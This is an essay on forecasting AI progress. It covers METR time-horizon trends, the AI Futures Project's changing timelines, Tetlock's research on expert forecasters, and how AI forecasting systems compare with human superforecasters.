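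*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a curve should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in places. Titotal has the better argument about the curve itself. The AI 2027 authors added the bend for theoretical reasons, not to follow the data more closely, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting. It was more like the seismologists' account of the sea floor, which gave a plausible reason for a bend that the data did not require. Lifland's reply reasonably defends publishing the model, but the least bad model can still be too weak to support a date.

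### What happened to the trend

The first results favored the critics. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but only 25 minutes at 80 percent success. tdo (2025) posted these figures on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*, where a commenter called the 25-minute figure strong evidence against AI 2027's superexponential curve. That curve projected four hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2025.

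Faster growth then became hard to dismiss. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, reported that horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. The faster trend had at first rested on only six data points, so a forecaster wary of overfitting had good reason to keep the seven-month line. But that November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported the same tenfold rate for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months. The bend in this trend was signal, unlike the one in Japan's earthquake record, which was probably noise. The post also predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but it had not done so by November.

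A one-hour figure in March 2025 that doubled every seven months would reach about seven hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours, nearly four times as much. If METR had used the same tasks throughout, the average doubling time would be about 4.2 months.

But METR had changed the tasks, and that alone can change a trend. For *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

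METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that set, so the old tasks could not have confirmed a horizon of 27 hours. The November figure comes from new, harder tasks. It understates progress if these are harder than old tasks of the same length, and overstates progress if METR overestimated how long people would need for them. Even an error as large as GPT-5's 55 percent would leave the result well above seven hours, so the seven-month trend was almost certainly too slow.

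A tenfold increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a more flexible curve and checked it on data held back from the fit, which guards against overfitting. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons between GPT-4 and early 2025 probably came from crossing this easier range. Growth since then is more impressive because it came beyond that range.

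One forecast from January 2026 held up well. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a median guess of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. The post's title refers to a result of about 12 hours only weeks after the forecast. By November the best result was 27 hours, close to the median guess, although on different tasks.

### From test tasks to real work

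Extending a trend to other kinds of work is also extrapolation. METR's tasks mostly have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks in the November update that required more judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

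*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such forecasts with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons estimated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. AI 2027's curve was more than 110 times too high for both companies.

The gap is real, but its size depends partly on the success rate. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. That suggests a 50 percent horizon of a few hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Naam also discusses the objections that some of the tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Still, data from researchers' actual work deserve more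 weight than a benchmark in predicting when AI will replace researchers, and on that evidence AI 2027's curve ran far too high.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

When AI 2027 came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work, and Kokotajlo's median was 2028. They then moved their dates later. By January 2026 the group was forecasting when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

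In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030 respectively. Kokotajlo (2026) explains in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the group had switched to METR's new task set and added new models, and that both men now assumed faster doubling. Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change may have been sensible, but he based it on judgment rather than a fitted curve. At his assumed doubling time of four months, it alone makes his date about six months earlier.

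Another update in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened the timelines slightly. The largest change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They defined this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

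Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Under their most aggressive model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4 percent chance, and they concluded that the model had been wrong.

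They then tried several simpler methods. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's "research taste," its skill at choosing what to investigate, gave a date in the second half of 2027. An exponential curve fitted to staff members' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Their original model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup. The date was later when they also required a speedup of only 1.2-fold in May.

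The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them depend on the same estimate or on data from the same company. The estimate is uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) makes a similar projection conditional on the acceleration compounding, in which case naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is the question Silver raised about bottlenecks. METR's estimate suggests that bottlenecks had not yet prevented a large speedup in AI research, but it does not test his bet about nanobots.

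The warning against overfitting does not settle whether timelines should be long or short, because a straight trend is also a simple model and this one reaches large numbers quickly. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of human work, in the autumn of 2028. Even at the old seven-month rate, it would get there in mid-2030. Someone who expects much slower progress on these tasks has to predict a downward bend that is not yet in the data, and needs a reason for it, just as AI 2027 needed one for its upward bend. Silver's bottlenecks could be such a reason. Naam's data supports a different case for longer timelines, which is that a system with a 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks may still be unable to do a researcher's job.

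## Foxes, hedgehogs and the record of AI forecasters

In the 1980s Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed fundamentally about how it was going and what would happen next. He decided to collect predictions he could check and wait to see whether they came true, as Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* The study became *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and Silver built much of his chapter on political prediction around it.

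Tetlock recruited 284 people who made a living commenting or advising on politics and economics, including academics, officials and journalists. By 2003 they had given him 82,361 forecasts. A typical question had three possible answers, and the expert gave each a probability. For example, a country's growth rate could stay in its usual range, rise above it or fall below it.

Tetlock scored the answers with a rule of the kind now usually called the Brier score. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, averaged over all forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70 percent chance, someone who says 70 percent can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, while someone who says 100 percent can expect 0.30. The rule therefore penalizes overconfidence. Tetlock also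 split the score into calibration and discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't.

The experts did little better than random guessing and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Silver reports that about 15 percent of the events they called impossible happened, and about 25 percent of the events they called certain did not.

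The experts' style of thinking affected their accuracy, while their education and political leaning made little difference. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between foxes, who combine many partial ideas, and hedgehogs, who reason from one big idea. He took the two terms from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own specialty, where they knew enough to explain away evidence that didn't fit their big idea.

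One defense of hedgehogs, which also applies to AI, is that someone who fears a disaster may overpredict it on purpose because failing to warn of it does more harm than a false alarm. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for this, the hedgehogs' disadvantage shrank but did not disappear.

He also objected when people took his study to mean that experts are useless. In *Superforecasting* (2015), he and Dan Gardner point out that the average expert did little better than chance on many, but not all, of the questions. Experts did best on questions about the next year, and their accuracy fell toward chance at three to five years. They also clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates.

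### What Silver takes from Tetlock

Silver ran his own smaller test on *The McLaughlin Group*, a weekly political talk show whose panelists ended each program with predictions. He reviewed nearly 1,000 of these predictions and left out those too vague to score. Of the rest, 338 were mostly or completely true and the same number were mostly or completely false. Television rewards bold, confident people, and Tetlock had found that the experts who gave the most press interviews tended to forecast worse.

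Silver advises forecasters to give probabilities, change them when the facts change, and look for consensus. His example of combining perspectives is the collapse of the Soviet Union. Analysts on the left tended to see that Mikhail Gorbachev was a sincere reformer, and analysts on the right tended to see that the Soviet economy was failing. Someone who believed both had a much better chance of predicting the collapse.

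He also reports that averaging several people's forecasts often cuts the error by 15 or 20 percent. The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 60 percent chance, another gives it 90 percent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The averaged forecast of 75 percent scores 0.0625. The gain of 0.0225 equals the variance of the two forecasts, so averaging helps most when people disagree and doesn't reduce an error they all share.

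### The fox's case on AI

These ideas have entered the AI debate mostly through Tetlock, president of the Forecasting Research Institute, rather than through Silver's book. Someone who distrusts hedgehogs will be wary of anyone who is certain that superintelligence is two years away, or that it will kill everybody.

The skeptical case usually starts from an outside view. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live, while believers in imminent superintelligence expect the largest and fastest transformation in history within a few years. Crazy things rarely happen, so the claim needs unusually strong evidence. A fox would add that a detailed scenario is only one of many possible outcomes, and that averaging many forecasts is safer than relying on any one scenario.

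One reply uses Narayanan and Kapoor's point that AI has no good reference class. If AI can speed up its own development, which electricity could not do, the pace of earlier technologies is a poor guide. Another reply is that average forecasts lag when things change quickly. If half the forecasters believe a new, faster trend and half expect a return to the old one, the average will be wrong in either case. If the faster trend is real, the average will stay too slow until the doubters accept it.

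Both replies are good reasons to distrust a very low estimate but little reason to believe a high one, since losing the reference class makes a forecaster more uncertain in both directions. Williams doesn't think the skeptical arguments are decisive either, and he thinks they cast doubt on the speed and scale of what is coming more than on its direction.

The people in this debate also don't divide neatly into foxes and hedgehogs. Eli Lifland, one of AI 2027's authors, has a top forecasting record, and his group has combined several methods and repeatedly changed its dates, as foxes do. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021 about AI up to 2026, and Williams says it has held up surprisingly well. But a skeptic who answers every new result by saying that technologies always spread slowly is reasoning from one big idea.

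### The 2022 tournament and its first results

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts answered the same questions. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, the tournament ran in four stages from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. They forecast alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

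In the tournament, the median forecast for extinction by AI was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, the figures that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Participants who thought the risk low argued, among other things, that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organize, since millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down.

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

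| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off every time. Treating the four results as independent gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favor of the experts over the superforecasters. The real ratio is much smaller, because the same run of progress in language models lies behind all four results.

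Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tons in 2024, while the median forecast was 320,000 tons among superforecasters and 600,000 among experts. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend, much as in Tetlock's first study. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation.

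### Who underestimated AI

The next two years went the same way. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months arrived in six to eighteen.

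Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters expected AI systems to reach a time horizon of three hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2026, and the systems did so in April. Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date was about 2054 for AI to solve a problem in the class of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Williams notes that AI produced a computer-checked solution to one of them in September 2026.

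Todd includes his own misses. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was 94 percent by September. He explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. This hedge was sensible at the time, but it made his forecasts lag behind actual progress, as averages of many people's forecasts can.

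Todd chose which forecasts to examine, and many of them depend on the same underlying progress, so the errors are closer to one large miss than to a dozen separate ones. Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. The company leaders' good record is also hard to interpret, because they see models before the public does but gain from optimism whether or not it is justified.

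The superforecasters' large errors about AI's progress in mathematics are only weak evidence that they are also wrong about extinction. Benchmarks bear mainly on how powerful AI becomes and much less on whether it would then kill everyone. A superforecaster who initially put the risk of extinction at 0.38 percent, then tripled the chance of sufficiently powerful AI and changed nothing else, would reach 1.1 percent, still well below the experts' median.

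The tournament's data support the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risk. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

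Forecasters' misses on AI capabilities do weaken the case for a low probability of extinction if that case relied on powerful AI seeming a century away, but not if it relied on the difficulty of killing people in remote places.

### Silver's forecast about AI forecasters

Silver has made one forecast about AI that can already be checked. On Conversations with Tyler in July 2025, Tyler Cowen reminded him that a year earlier he had expected AI to need at least 10 to 15 years to match human superforecasters. Silver said that was "probably about right." Cowen expected it to take one to two years.

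Silver's main reason was that forecasting, unlike a mathematics competition problem, deals with a system whose inputs keep changing. Language models were very bad at poker, where a player has to adapt quickly to opponents. He suspected that the companies' success at the Mathematical Olympiad came partly from teaching to the test. Forecasting also draws on general knowledge and rules of thumb that he thought would be hard to learn by imitation. Silver guessed that by studying the taste of his partner, an artist with an excellent eye, he could get his own to about a B+, but a B+ trader often loses in a market.

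Cowen replied that superforecasters "just have good methods, and they're disciplined," and thought a five-page prompt written by five of them might be enough.

Three months later, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger tested the two predictions by name in *How well can large language models predict the future?* They run the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench, which gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions about the future every two weeks. Half come from data series, such as whether an inflation rate will rise, and half from prediction sites. Superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best AI model had 0.101. Models were improving by 0.016 a year. If that trend continued in a straight line, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Tetlock's best guess was sometime in 2026, according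 to Marginal Revolution's *From the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025).

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that two equally good forecasters would show a gap at least this large in that direction about 41 percent of the time. This result is compatible with equal skill, but also with a modest gap in either direction.

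Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024, largely alone and with little updating, while the AI systems answered different questions in 2026. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute conceded that its comparison becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with human forecasters for the fall.

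Another problem is that systems can see the current market probability on the half of ForecastBench's questions that come from prediction sites, and some copy it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market probabilities in its prompt. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by August, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten the market. Ranking first on those market questions is therefore weak evidence of independent judgment.

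Metaculus provides a fairer comparison, because people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. On August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the open Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, including first, after taking third place in the spring. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with one of the competing AI companies, compares these standings to exhibition results. Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025, just before Silver spoke, the professionals led by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a year later they led by 0.26 points, far too little to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

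On short-range questions of this kind, Silver was wrong by about a decade and Cowen was right. Silver described the models of mid-2025 fairly but assumed that their weaknesses would last. The people who extrapolated from past trends did better, as one would expect from Tetlock's first study.

The AI systems also won with a method Silver underrated. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, filters it and combines the forecasts of several models. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind in August 2026. He now thinks that human forecasters often use judgment as a substitute for analysis they don't have time to do. A model can do a week of his research in half an hour, and one read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. Silver did predict that companies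 would patch the models' gaps by stacking "model on top of model," but he expected it to take much longer. These systems are foxes of a sort, since they rely on base rates, many sources and averages.

### Questions AI forecasters have yet to master

AI forecasters have shown much less skill on questions that would help someone make a decision. These include conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The experts he consulted in November thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

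Causal questions are harder. Suppose a forecaster correctly says that a bad economy is more likely in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. Their victory might not be the cause, because a bad economy in 2026 could both help them win and last into the next year. Nobody can rerun the election to check, so the institute is testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

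Long-range accuracy is unproven for both people and machines. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Alexander asked one AI system how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It read 212 sources in five minutes and gave an estimate of 7 percent. A second system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because all three could be making the same mistake, and nobody will know until 2040.

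Both human and AI forecasters have been weak at predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters of both kinds gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. A computer-checked solution to one of the problems came in September, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.
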